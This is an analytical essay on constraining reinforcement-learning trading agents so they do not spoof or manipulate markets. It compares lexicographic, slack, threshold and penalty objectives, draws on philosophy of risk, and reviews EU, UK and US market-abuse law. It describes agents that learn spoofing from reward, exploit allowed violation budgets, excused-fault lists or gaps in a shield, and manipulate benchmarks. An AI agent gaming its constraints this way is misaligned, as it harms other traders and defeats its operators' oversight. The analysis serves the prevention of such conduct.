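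In tests on 12 simulated robot tasks from two collections, the method stayed within the cost limit on every task and had the highest average reward in each collection. The table compares it with FISOR, which uses hard safety constraints, and LSPC-O, which trains separate models for safety and reward.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium: reward | Safety Gymnasium: share of limit used | Bullet Safety Gym: reward | Bullet Safety Gym: share of limit used |
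|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 65% | 0.61 | 50% |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 15% | 0.54 | 23% |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 14% | 0.40 | 1% |

If safety ranked above reward, LexiSafe would come last in this table. On a task with a hopping robot, LSPC-O scored 0.69 with zero cost, while LexiSafe scored 0.70 with a cost of half its limit. LSPC-O would place higher under a strict ranking. Yang and colleagues score the methods differently because their definition of the problem includes a cost limit, $\kappa$, and the reward phase may use any policy within it. They state that how far a policy stays below the limit doesn't matter. "Lexicographic" here describes the order of training, and the objective still allows a cost budget.

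The order of training seems to help. In a driving simulator, an agent trained to put avoiding crashes above avoiding speeding, and both above reward, met both safety limits. Other agents were trained on a single weighted sum, with weights on crashes of up to 5,000, and none reliably met the limits. This is evidence that penalties are hard to tune, although it comes from one environment and one training method.

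### Thresholds and slack

Other methods build a violation budget into the ranking. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace an expected cost $Q$ with $\max(K, Q)$, where $K$ is a threshold. If $K$ is five, policies with zero, two and five expected violations all score five on compliance. The agent then chooses between them on profit, so it has a budget of five expected violations.

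Unlike an agent with an ordinary budget, this agent comes as close to the threshold as possible if no policy can meet it. It also checks the threshold in every state, which Giuseppi and Pietrabissa describe as conservative. Checking every state would rule out the single draw with a 2% chance of a year of spoofing, because once the draw selects spoofing, the agent expects 250 violations. It would not rule out spoofing on five fixed dates.

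*Slack* is the amount by which a lexicographic agent may fall short of the best achievable result on the higher goal to do better on the lower one. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib used it in a 2015 algorithm, and their proof that the algorithm converges assumes that each goal has some. For a trading agent with slack $\sigma$, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N] \le \min_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[N] + \sigma$$

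There is a good practical reason to want it. Suppose each honest trading day carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of counting as manipulation, perhaps because a dropped connection can leave the wrong order in the market. An idle day carries no risk. A year of honest trading then has an expected count of

$$250 \times 0.00001 = 0.0025$$

or one accidental violation every 400 years. Idleness has an expected count of zero, so the strict agent never trades. It gives up 2.5 million dollars a year to avoid 0.0025 violations, which amounts to a billion dollars per violation, and it would give up any larger sum too.

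A slack of 0.01 violations a year gets the agent trading again. Honest trading needs only 0.0025 of this, and the agent uses the other 0.0075 for deliberate spoofing:

$$2{,}500{,}000 + 40{,}000 \times 0.0075 = 2{,}500{,}300$$

The extra 300 dollars is trivial, but the slack is a budget again, with the same shadow price of 40,000 dollars.

The designer could set the slack at exactly 0.0025, which works as long as the accident rate is exactly what the designer assumed. An honest day earns 10,000 dollars and uses 0.00001 violations. The same allowance would earn only 40 cents from spoofing, so the agent uses all the slack for honest trading. But if the firm then buys better equipment and halves the accident rate, half the slack becomes free, and the agent uses it to spoof. To avoid this, the firm would have to lower the slack every time it made its systems more reliable.

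### Absolute prohibitions under uncertainty

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised the same difficulty for absolute moral rules in their 2006 paper, *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, a skier is about to cause several people's deaths, and the only way to save them is to kill the skier. They assume that an absolutist forbids this if the skier poses the threat unintentionally, and ask what the absolutist should do when nobody can be sure whether the threat is intentional.

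Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how sure of guilt a court must be if it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. He considers three natural answers, and each has a close counterpart in reinforcement learning.

| Answer | When an act is forbidden | Counterpart | What the 250-day agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate no risk | The chance of a violation is above zero | Strict ranking, or a budget of zero | Never trades, if honest trading carries any risk |
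| Only certainty counts | The chance is 100% | A limit of $\Pr(A_t) < 1$ each day | Spoofs with a probability just under 100% every day |
| Set a threshold | The chance is above some level $t$ | A limit of $\Pr(A_t) \le t$ each day | Spoofs with probability $t$ every day |

Because courts are never certain of guilt, a ban on punishing the innocent would end criminal punishment if it tolerated no risk, and would prohibit nothing if it applied only to certain violations. Huemer objects that risk thresholds break a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is permissible whether or not a person does the other, then doing both should be permissible. Yet two acts can each carry a risk just below the threshold and together exceed it. Philosophers call this the problem of agglomeration, and it is also why the same limit on the chance of spoofing is much weaker when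 applied daily than when applied yearly.

An absolutist might apply the threshold to a whole series of acts. Huemer replies that the standard of proof would then depend on who was on the jury. Jurors who had earlier convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might have to be 99% sure the next time, while a new jury could convict at 95%. Engineers have built the same dependence on past risks into agents with a remaining-budget counter. Such an agent may take a risk in January that it has to refuse in December, purely because of the risks it took in between. This seems odd but tolerable for a machine, though it would be harder to defend to a trader who lost money in January.

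Another possible rule would limit the risk to each individual. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a war by killing one person with a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent people. If nobody may bear a risk above 10%, the soldier has to destroy a city. The example is extreme, but this kind of rule would also allow spoofing that is certain to harm someone, as long as each trader's chance of being a victim is small enough.

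Absolutists can also try to limit the prohibition to intentional harm. People usually know what they intend, so they can be nearly certain of complying. Similarly, a constraint that copied the American ban's test of intent would not count the dropped connections. Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be completely certain of their own intentions. Huemer adds the case of a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender. The pilot claims not to have intended to harm innocent people, since the plan would have worked equally well if everyone there had been a soldier. García Arenas's thesis describes a similar case, in which some agents place misleading orders but would also do well if those orders filled.

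### Pricing the risk after all

Huemer's solution is to give up infinite weights. If a certain violation has weight $W$, a violation with probability $p$ has weight $pW$. This is the penalty method from the start of this section, and it does surprisingly well in the example with accidents. The agent trades honestly if an honest day is worth more than its risk, and refuses to spoof if the penalty exceeds the gain:

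$$10{,}000 > 0.00001\,W \qquad \text{and} \qquad W > 40{,}000$$

Any penalty between about 40,000 dollars and a billion dollars satisfies both conditions. At ten million dollars, an honest day costs the agent 100 dollars in expected penalties, so it trades every day and never spoofs. Neither the strict ranking nor the slack of 0.01 produces this behavior. The agent also has no allowance to use up, because it pays for every violation, including the first.

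The drawback is that the agent will spoof if doing so would add 11 million dollars, which is the problem that motivated the ranking. The dispute is whether a firm should accept an objective that works in every market it expects but would, in principle, allow spoofing for a large enough profit. Anyone who thinks it shouldn't has to explain how the agent may trade at all, since every honest order carries some compliance risk.

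An infinite penalty doesn't help. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, identified two problems with it, which Martin Smith (2025) describes in detail in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. One is permissiveness, meaning that it allows choices it should rule out. Suppose a doctor must choose between three medicines that cure a fatal disease but carry a 20%, a 1% and a minuscule risk of death. If death is infinitely bad, all three have an expected value of minus infinity, so they tie and the doctor may choose any of them. Similarly, honest trading with a 1 in 100,000 risk of manipulation would tie with spoofing every day. A ranking avoids this because it compares the probabilities themselves.

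A ranking also doesn't solve the problem of risk. A short drive to buy painkillers for a friend's headache carries a tiny chance of killing someone, so if lives rank strictly above headaches, nobody is allowed to make the drive.

### Replies in defense of absolute rules

In a later paper, *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach argues that the critics have considered too few rules. He proves that a fixed threshold can't satisfy a set of reasonable conditions, such as treating equivalent acts alike, although a rule that compares the available acts can. One such rule is to choose the act with the highest expected rightness and consider other benefits only to break ties.

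This rule is the same as the strict ranking. It permits the least wrongful act available, even if that act carries some risk. This helps a great deal in ordinary life, where no option is perfectly safe, since even staying at home might break a forgotten promise. But a trading agent does have a perfectly safe option, which is to do nothing. Lee-Stronach accepts that under this rule the slightest prospect of acting rightly outweighs any certain benefit.

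He also offers a less strict rule, in which the value of doing good levels off when it conflicts with doing right, so that even very large benefits total less than the value of compliance. A designer could write something close to this into a training objective. Suppose the agent gets no credit for yearly profits above 50 million dollars and no blame for losses beyond 50 million, and each violation costs it 150 million. No act can then improve its credited profit by more than 100 million, so an act that is sure to be a violation always lowers its total. A day of honest trading has an expected penalty of 1,500 dollars and earns 10,000, so the agent still trades.

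This is the best of the formulas so far for the example, and a designer can use it with ordinary training methods. However, it gives the agent no reason to limit a loss once it passes $50 million, so the firm needs a separate limit on losses. The agent would never choose an action it was sure was a violation, but it would still weigh uncertain violations against profit, accepting a 1% chance of one for a gain of more than $1.5 million.

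Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends thresholds against the complaint that any particular number is arbitrary. He uses *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if, for every level of value, it has at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it has a better chance. His example is someone who has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise is better than any ordinary benefit, and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the promise exists:

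| Option | Promise exists (probability $p$) | No promise (probability $1-p$) |
|---|---|---|
| Help paint | $+\infty$ | 5 |
| Go to the game | $-\infty$ | 20 |

The chance of an outcome worth at least 20 is $p$ for painting and $1-p$ for the game. Painting does at least as well at every other level, so it dominates exactly when $p \ge 1-p$, or $p \ge 0.5$. This threshold follows from the structure of the problem, so nobody has to pick it.

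For a trading firm, the difficulty is that a limit of one half for each order would let the agent place orders with a 49% chance of being manipulation. Dominance gives only a minimum standard, so the firm could add a stricter rule, but it would have to justify that rule's number in some other way. Tarsney calls his own reply on agglomeration intuitively imperfect.

### Abnormal risks and improbable ones

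Both Lee-Stronach and Martin Smith suggest ignoring risks below some very small threshold, which lawyers and philosophers call *de minimis*. Under this rule, a person may drive to the pharmacy. In the trading example, a daily threshold of 0.0001 would let the agent ignore the risk of a dropped connection and trade honestly. But a profit-seeking agent could also stay below the threshold by spoofing at random with a probability of 0.00009 each day. Over a year, it would expect to commit 0.0225 violations and gain 900 dollars.

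Smith raises the same kind of worry with a pile of ten million pills. One is poisoned, the others cure headaches, and nobody can tell them apart. The chance of handing a friend the poisoned pill is tiny, so a rule that ignores tiny chances allows giving the friend a pill from the pile. Smith proposes ignoring risks because they are *abnormal*, not merely because they are improbable. In his wider work, an event is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation. If a car's brakes fail on the way to the pharmacy, people look for the cause. Picking the poisoned pill would be terrible luck, but it would need no more explanation than picking any other.

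The distinction fits trading agents well. When a dropped connection leaves an order in the market, an engineer will look for the fault, but when an agent spoofs because of its own random draw, there is no fault to find, since the agent is working as trained. Abnormality therefore separates residual violations from permitted ones, even when both are equally rare. The thresholds and slacks cannot do this because they depend only on how likely a violation is.

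A designer could put a rough version into a training objective by listing the faults that count as abnormal, such as a lost connection or an exchange outage, and having the simulator record when they occur. Let $N_0$ be the number of violations that happen without any of these faults. The agent minimizes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N_0]$ first and maximizes profit second. If accidents happen only through the listed faults, honest trading and idleness both score zero, so the agent trades for the profit. Any positive probability of spoofing makes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N_0]$ positive, so a policy that spoofs ranks below both. An ordinary budget of zero on $N_0$ gives the same answer, so the result depends mostly on how a violation is defined and very little on the ranking.

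The list of excused faults is the weak point. If the connection often drops in the first minutes of trading, the agent could learn to leave large misleading orders in the market then, because the resulting violations would not count. The designer should therefore list only faults that the agent can neither cause nor predict. An abnormal fault can also happen every week if the firm neglects its equipment. Smith's framework includes ordinary probability as well as abnormality, and a firm would likewise need to measure how often excused faults lead to violations and repair whatever causes them.

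## Whether market abuse law is as absolute as it sounds

The argument for a budget of zero assumes that the law permits no manipulation. If the law already tolerated some, a small positive budget might only match that tolerance. The legal texts contain words such as "likely", "legitimate" and "serious", which leave room for judgment.

A budget is an allowance, so whether one more day of spoofing is acceptable depends on how many there have already been. Three features of the law can look like an allowance but aren't one. A narrow definition leaves some conduct outside the ban, and that conduct is lawful however often it is repeated. Regulators can choose not to pursue a violation, but it is still a violation. Scaled penalties are lighter for small violations than for large ones, but even the first violation can be penalized.

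### Misleading orders in European law

Article 12 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation by orders and trades in two main ways. The first covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals, or that hold a price at an artificial level. The second covers orders that affect the price, or are likely to, and use "a fictitious device or any other form of deception or contrivance". The article's examples include algorithmic trading, where placing or cancelling orders counts as manipulation if it has an effect described in either definition and, for instance, makes genuine orders harder for others to identify.

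Neither definition mentions the trader's state of mind. For false information in the media and false inputs to benchmarks, the same article requires that the person "knew, or ought to have known" that the information was false. Lawmakers left this requirement out for misleading orders, so the natural reading is that an order can be manipulative even if nobody meant it to be. The definition based on deception is harder to separate from intent.

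The word "likely" applies to each order separately, with no running total, so it is part of the definition of manipulation, though a designer might see a tolerance for risk in it. An order with a one in a thousand chance of misleading anyone isn't likely to mislead, and the regulation gives no figure for how likely is too likely. But this gives little protection to an agent that spoofs at random on 1% of days, because a large buy order from an agent that is about to sell may be very likely to mislead other traders, however rarely the agent places one.

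The word "gives" covers orders that actually mislead, even if they were unlikely to. Suppose a dropped connection leaves a large unwanted order in the market and the price moves. Unlike the American ban on spoofing, the European definition makes no exception for accidents, so a strict regulator could treat the leftover order as a false signal of demand. A designer who excludes such accidents from the constraint cost may be following only American law.

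Article 15 also bans attempts to manipulate the market. The word "attempt" suggests that somebody was trying to do so, but the regulation doesn't define it. The preamble mentions activity that starts but isn't completed, for example because technology fails. If an agent proposes a spoofing order and the shield blocks it, an activity has started and technology has stopped it from being completed. It seems hard to call this an attempt if nobody at the firm wanted the order, but the text doesn't rule it out.

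A trader accused of sending misleading signals has one defense, which is to prove both that they had legitimate reasons and that their conduct fits a market practice the national regulator has formally accepted. Before accepting a practice, the regulator has to consider whether it is transparent, whether it lets supply and demand work properly, and whether it improves liquidity. Spoofing would be hard to justify as transparent. The regulator must also notify the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) at least three months in advance, and review accepted practices at least every two years.

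### Limits on volume and price

Article 5 comes closest to an allowance, because it exempts some trading from the ban on manipulation. A company that buys back its own shares tends to push up their price, but it is protected if it publishes the full details beforehand, reports its trades and stays within limits on price and volume. The buyback's sole purpose must also be one of three, such as reducing the company's capital or supplying shares to employees. The detailed rules cap a day's purchases at 25% of the share's average daily volume, so whether a purchase is protected can depend on how much the company has already bought that day. A similar exemption lets banks support the price of newly issued securities for a limited period.

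This is a real allowance by size, with a running total and a numerical limit. However, it covers open buying for an approved purpose, so other traders know that the company is in the market and why. A firm that announced its five spoofing days in advance would presumably earn nothing from them. A company that goes over the limit loses only its guaranteed protection, and its buying isn't automatically manipulation.

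Lawmakers used thresholds elsewhere in the regulation. Article 17, for example, exempts companies with low carbon emissions from a duty to publish inside information about emission allowances. The lack of a threshold in Article 15 therefore looks deliberate.

The size of orders does matter as evidence. An annex to the regulation, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Annex I*, lists signs of manipulation for regulators and traders to consider, including whether the orders make up a significant proportion of the day's trading. Neither a large share nor a small one is conclusive. In Wang's trading in Mabuchi Motor certificates, a few small orders moved the best price on offer by more than 4%.

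### Criminal law in Europe and Britain

European criminal law is narrower. A separate 2014 directive requires member states to make market manipulation a crime "at least in serious cases and when committed intentionally" (Better Regulation, *Article 5 Market manipulation*, 2014). This requirement covers orders that give false signals, but not orders that are merely likely to give them. Member states must set a maximum prison sentence of at least four years for the cases it covers.

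The nearest thing to a size threshold in the European rules on manipulation is the word "serious", which determines what penalties are available. A country may decide that a spoofer who made 50 euros hasn't committed a crime. But the spoofing is still unlawful, and the regulator could still punish the trader, because Article 15 doesn't require manipulation to be serious.

The United Kingdom kept the regulation's definition of manipulation when it left the European Union, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces it. The criminal directive never applied there. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, creating a false impression of a market or a price is a crime only if the person intended to create that impression. The prosecution must also prove a further element, such as an intention to induce others to trade. The act doesn't limit the crime to serious cases.

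When the FCA recently wrote market abuse rules for cryptoassets, it kept the structure of the existing UK regulation wherever possible, according to *PS26/9*, a summary of the final rules by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

### Three mental elements in one American provision

The American ban on spoofing is one of three bans that Congress put side by side in section 4c(a)(5) of the Commodity Exchange Act in 2010. They require three different states of mind:

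| Banned conduct | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| "Violating bids or offers", such as buying at a higher price than the lowest one on offer | None |
| Disrupting orderly trading in the closing period, when the exchange sets its official price | Intent or recklessness |
| Spoofing | Intent to cancel the order before it trades |

*Deterring Disruption* (Kluchenek, 2013) describes the ban on violating bids or offers as an apparent strict liability rule, which a trader can break without being at fault. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, reads it the same way. Congress was therefore willing to ban some conduct regardless of intent, but chose not to do so for spoofing.

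The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains how the regulator applies all three. Reckless, negligent or accidental conduct isn't spoofing, and neither is canceling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade.

Trading companies and industry groups had asked the CFTC to narrow the ban further. One company wanted to exempt any order that other traders could have accepted, for however short a time. Others wanted to exempt partly filled orders, or to limit the ban to traders who meant to mislead the market. The CFTC declined to require intent to mislead, and it gave partly filled orders no automatic exemption. It also stated that a single instance can violate the ban. A pattern can help to show what the trader intended, but it is not required.

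The spoofing ban therefore defines the offence narrowly but permits no amount of it. Even one order placed with the forbidden intent is unlawful, although a trader may cancel a thousand orders in good faith.

The narrow definition could matter a great deal for learning agents. Coscia had a plan, and the programmer he hired testified about it. If an agent learns to spoof from reward alone, perhaps nobody ever intended to cancel the orders. When the agent places an order, its policy may already make cancellation almost certain, but no settled rule treats that as intent.

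The two systems also differ in how they apply to the agents in García Arenas's thesis that would profit even if their misleading orders filled. It is hard to argue that such an agent intends to cancel. Under the European definition, a regulator could instead ask only whether the order was likely to give a misleading signal, although the firm would reply that an offer it was glad to honor wasn't misleading.

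### Recklessness, negligence and fraud

A firm that escapes the spoofing ban may still face broader American rules. CFTC Rule 180.1 bans manipulative devices and fraud, including attempts, in futures, swaps and commodities. It covers both intentional and reckless conduct. Rule 10b-5, the best-known securities rule, requires intent to deceive, though many courts accept recklessness instead.

Recklessness is a demanding standard. The CFTC's 2013 guidance uses the courts' long-standing definition, under which people are reckless only if they fall so far short of ordinary care that they could hardly have been unaware of what they were doing. Courts apply this differently under Rule 10b-5. Under a 1977 decision that the guidance cites, it is enough that the danger was so obvious that the person must have known of it, while the test in a 2010 decision is the defendant's actual state of mind. A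 firm that saw its agent spoof in a simulator and deployed it anyway would find it hard to defend itself under either approach, but a firm that tested carefully and saw no spoofing would probably not be reckless.

Two other provisions apply to securities. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act bans "a series of transactions" that moves a price or creates apparent trading activity, if the purpose is to induce others to trade. "Series" is the only word in any of these bans that sets a minimum number of transactions, but a trading program can complete a series in under a second, so the minimum doesn't allow a whole day of spoofing. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act covers fraud in the offer or sale of securities, and the Supreme Court held in 1980 that two of its three parts require only negligence. An agent that pushes up a share price and then sells could therefore expose its firm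 to a civil case even if nobody was reckless.

### One unintended spoofing day

Suppose the firm in the 250-day example trained its agent with a budget of zero and put a shield around it. Although nobody intended or expected it, the agent finds a sequence of orders that the shield's rules don't block, and it spoofs for one day. It earns an extra 40,000 dollars, and the firm switches it off that evening.

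| Rule | State of mind required | How it would probably treat the day |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK bans on misleading orders | None stated | A violation by the firm |
| EU criminal directive | Intent, in serious cases | No duty on countries to make it a crime |
| UK criminal offense | Intent to create the false impression | Not a crime |
| US spoofing ban | Intent to cancel | Not a violation, unless a court finds intent in the agent or its makers |
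| US ban on disrupting the closing period | Intent or recklessness | A violation only if the conduct disrupted the close and the firm was reckless |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 and Rule 10b-5 | Intent or recklessness | Not a violation if the firm was careful |
| Section 17(a), in part | Negligence | A possible violation if the agent sold shares and the firm was careless |

The European result follows from the wording of the law, because a company counts as a "person" and the orders were likely to mislead. The result isn't certain, because the learning agent is a new kind of case and a court might still require some fault.

 

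The number of violations affects only the penalty. Each member state must let its regulator take back the profit, here 40,000 dollars, and fine a company, with the maximum fine set at no less than 15 million euros or 15% of its annual turnover. Under Article 31, the regulator weighs the gravity and duration of the violation, the profit, the firm's degree of responsibility and what it did to prevent a repetition. A careful firm whose agent spoofed on one day should therefore receive a much lighter penalty than one whose agent spoofed all year. A manager responsible for repeated manipulation can also be permanently banned from running investment firms.

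The regulator might also take no action. The FCA promises "stronger, faster action where harm is greatest" in its *Regulatory Priorities* (2026) for wholesale markets. This implies that it will pursue some cases less hard than others. A firm can't treat this as permission, because the FCA has not named a level of manipulation that it will ignore, and it can change its priorities.

American law comes close to treating the first spoofing day differently from later ones. The first may be innocent because nobody foresaw it. If the firm finds out and keeps the agent running, the second day looks reckless and the tenth looks intentional. The difference comes from what the firm knows, even though it resembles an allowance of one day. A firm that plans for one spoofing day a year already knows on the first day that its agent spoofs, so an engineer can't turn the law's leniency toward unforeseen spoofing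 into a budget.

### Regulators on learning systems

Several European regulators have recently discussed systems that manipulate markets without being told to. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, is the most direct. Its *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) warns that a self-learning algorithm could discover spoofing by itself, that constraints in the training objective may not fully remove such behavior, and that later training can weaken those constraints. The AFM wants firms to be able to show that their constraints still work after deployment and retraining.

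The AFM also states that firms remain fully accountable for what their systems do, however complex the technology. This leaves no obvious room for a manipulation budget, although the document is an exploratory study and not a set of rules. The AFM calls on supervisors to define clear accountability standards before trading agents are widely used, which suggests that it considers the present standards incomplete.

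ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding guide for national regulators and firms, says that firms must block orders that exceed limits on price, size or number of messages, but may set those limits according to their own risk tolerance. The limits are meant to stop erroneous orders, such as one with too many zeros. ESMA does not also let firms choose how much manipulation they are willing to risk. For learning systems, it advises firms to consider testing an algorithm again after retraining it, and to watch for small adjustments that add up to a large change.

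In Britain, the FCA's *Emerging technology horizon scan 2026* considers groups of autonomous agents that spoof or collude without anyone intending it. It describes a "disconnection between intention and action", where financial crime could occur with no human involved in carrying it out. The scan explores possible futures and isn't guidance, so it doesn't settle who would be liable. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had already warned in April 2025 that trading models might manipulate markets without their managers intending it or knowing about it.

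None of these documents permits even a limited amount of manipulation. They are weak evidence of how a regulator would treat a particular firm, because none of them decides a case. The CFTC's guidance is stronger evidence on spoofing, but it dates from 2013, concerns traders' intent, and does not cover agents that learn to spoof by themselves.

### What would settle the question

For Europe, a ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union on a case like the single spoofing day would help most. The court would have to decide whether a firm violates Article 15 when its agent sends misleading signals that nobody intended and that reasonable care would not have prevented. If the firm does, accidents belong in the constraint cost. Otherwise, the definition of manipulation is narrower than its wording suggests, and the designer can leave accidents out.

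The European Commission could act sooner by adding signs of manipulation specific to learning agents, because Article 12 lets it clarify those signs to keep up with technology. Creating an allowance would require either an amendment to the regulation or a national regulator's formal acceptance of the practice.

In the United States, it is an open question whose intent counts when an agent has learned to cancel its orders. A court could look to the people who trained the agent, to those who kept it running, or to the agent's own policy. A firm that never expected its agent to spoof has a good defense to a spoofing charge if intent has to come from a person, but if a policy that reliably cancels is enough, the first order placed under that policy is already a violation. The CFTC could address this in new guidance, and it also has the power to make rules against spoofing and other disruptive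 practices.

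## What a documented budget would show about a firm

A manipulation budget is a number in a firm's code, usually repeated in the documents that describe the model. A prosecutor could present it as a decision to tolerate crime, while the firm could argue that it chose the number to limit crime, since its agent would have spoofed every day without the constraint. Which account is more convincing depends largely on what the firm knew when it chose the number.

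### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 text on which many US states based their criminal law, distinguishes three states of mind that people often confuse. People act *purposely* if they want the result. They act *knowingly* if they are practically certain that it will happen, whether or not they want it. They act *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. In a standard classroom example, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on his cargo. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows that they will.

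A designer who sets $d = 5$ resembles this man in one respect, because the designer wants profit. Whether that satisfies a ban's intent requirement depends on the country. In England, under the House of Lords' 1998 decision in *Woollin*, a jury may find that a defendant intended a result if it was virtually certain and the defendant foresaw it. In Germany, people can act intentionally if they see a result as possible and accept it, and a written budget looks a lot like acceptance. American law varies by statute. In a 1978 antitrust case against United States Gypsum, the Supreme Court held that knowledge of an agreement's probable effects could support a conviction, but the spoofing ban requires intent to cancel and does not mention knowledge.

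### Knowing that some violations will occur

A firm usually can't tell from a budget when the agent will spoof or who will lose money. Kenneth Simons discusses this kind of ignorance in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), where he distinguishes *individualized knowledge* from *statistical knowledge*. A driver who goes through an intersection aware that the car will probably hit a particular pedestrian has individualized knowledge. A company that starts a large construction project, confident that some workers will be injured, has statistical knowledge. The law usually treats the driver as much more culpable, and Simons gives a qualified defense of this. Without a distinction like this, any hospital or railway that operated for long enough would count as knowingly killing people.

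How much a firm knows depends on the policy as well as on the budget:

| What the firm runs | Expected spoofing days a year | Chance of any spoofing in a year | What the firm can foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, $d = 5$, five fixed dates | 5 | 100% | Spoofing, and the dates |
| One agent, $d = 5$, 2% chance each day | 5 | 99.4% | Spoofing, but not the dates |
| One agent, $d = 5$, one 2% draw for the year | 5 | 2% | A risk of spoofing |
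| One agent, $d = 0.01$ | 0.01 | At most 1% | A risk of spoofing |
| 500 independent agents, $d = 0.01$ each, constant daily chance | 5 | 99.3% | Spoofing, but not which agent |

A firm whose agent spoofs on fixed dates has something close to individualized knowledge. If the agent has a 2% chance of spoofing each day, the firm has statistical knowledge, and if a single yearly draw decides whether the agent spoofs all year, the firm has neither. It would be strange if a firm could escape a charge of knowing about spoofing by concentrating it in one year. The Model Penal Code partly addresses this problem, because a conditional purpose can still count. A person who plans to rob a shop if the door is unlocked intends to rob it, and a firm that deliberately plans to spoof all year if a random number comes up is in much the same position.

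Simons's construction company takes precautions against every injury and would be better off if none occurred, whereas the agent with a budget of five gets its extra 200,000 dollars from the violations. This difference matters more than ignorance of dates and names. Someone who buries a mine under a public path doesn't know who will step on it either, and nobody would accept that as an excuse. The precautions and the value of the building seem to be the main reasons for excusing the company, and planned spoofing has neither.

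For a single agent with $d = 0.01$, a prosecutor cannot claim that the firm is practically certain of a violation. The remaining charge would be recklessness, and the prosecutor would have to show that a 1% chance is both substantial and unjustifiable. The firm could reasonably argue that the risk is not substantial, but it would have a poor argument that the risk is justified.

With 500 such agents, the chance that at least one will spoof is 99.3%. Adding up risks in this way is contentious, because a careful driver who drives long enough to make a fatal crash likely still doesn't kill knowingly. It seems fairer here, since the firm made one decision about one policy and then copied that policy 500 times. The firm also knew the number of copies, so it could have calculated the combined risk in advance.

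### A benchmark manipulator without a plan

The evidence against human manipulators is usually a plan, or a pattern of trading that makes sense only as part of one. In *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, Barr, Rauterberg and colleagues argue that a trained agent can leave enforcers without proof of either intent or a manipulative act. They base this on an experiment with a *financial benchmark*, a published price or rate used to calculate payments under other contracts.

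A small invented example shows how such an agent can profit. Suppose that the benchmark is the average price of the day's trades, weighted by size. Other traders exchange 90,000 shares at 10 dollars, and the agent buys 10,000 at 10.20. The benchmark is then

$$\frac{90{,}000 \times 10 + 10{,}000 \times 10.20}{100{,}000} = 10.02$$

If the shares are worth 10 dollars, the agent has overpaid by 2,000 dollars. But if it also holds a contract that pays the benchmark price on 500,000 shares, the extra two cents per share bring it 10,000 dollars, which the seller of the contract loses.

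*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), the technical companion to the legal article, simulates a market with a manipulator that profits from the benchmark in this way. Some versions of the manipulator follow simple programmed strategies, and others use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy. The other traders don't learn from the market and use "zero-intelligence" strategies, which are simple rules with a large random element.

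With manipulation, the manipulator earned less from trading but significantly more from the benchmark. The traders' combined gains from the market alone fell. They rose when the manipulator's benchmark profits were included, but that total leaves out the people on the other side of its benchmark position, who paid for those profits. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn this behavior from reward, though the other traders in it never learn and may be easier to exploit than real ones.

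The agent makes genuine purchases without lying to anyone or needing to cancel orders, so only the reason for buying separates manipulation from unusually aggressive buying. When people were behind such trades, American enforcers have looked for the reason in the firm's records. In 2014 the SEC brought a case against Athena Capital Research, whose program made large trades in the last two seconds of almost every trading day and pushed closing prices in its favor. Staff had named the program "Gravy" and discussed in emails how to adjust it. Athena paid $1 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings.

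Without such records, the same kind of case can fail. The CFTC sued the trading firm DRW over bids it placed while an exchange was calculating a settlement price that affected the value of contracts DRW already held. In 2018 a federal judge in New York ruled for the firm. DRW believed the contracts were worth more than it bid and was willing to trade at those prices, and the judge found that the CFTC hadn't proved that the resulting prices were artificial.

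A firm that trains an agent on profit alone may have no equivalent of the Gravy emails. Its engineers can truthfully testify that they asked for profit, never mentioned the benchmark, and can't explain why the neural network buys when it does. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite a similar concern about rules that lawmakers designed around human intent and accountability.

Trading patterns are still useful evidence. In Coscia's case, the appeals court noted that about 36% of his small orders on one exchange were filled, compared with less than 0.1% of his large ones. An agent that spoofs would probably leave a similar pattern. That pattern could be very convincing evidence of what the agent does, but it would not show who, if anyone, intended it.

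### What the training records add

A documented budget would give an investigator some of the missing evidence. Suppose the firm in the 250-day example keeps its code and training logs. The code defines a spoofing day and sets the limit at $d = 5$ a year. The definition shows that the firm knew what the conduct was and had a way to recognize it. The logs show that the agent averaged 5.0 spoofing days a year over the last thousand simulated years and that the multiplier settled at 40,000 dollars. The firm therefore knew, or could have known by reading the logs, that the agent spoofed up to its limit and would earn another 40,000 dollars from one more spoofing day.

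The same budget would be much weaker evidence with different logs. If the average is 0.1 and the multiplier is zero, the agent gained nothing from its allowance, and the budget in the code shows only that somebody was careless or very cautious about training. An investigator should therefore ask for the multiplier as well as the budget.

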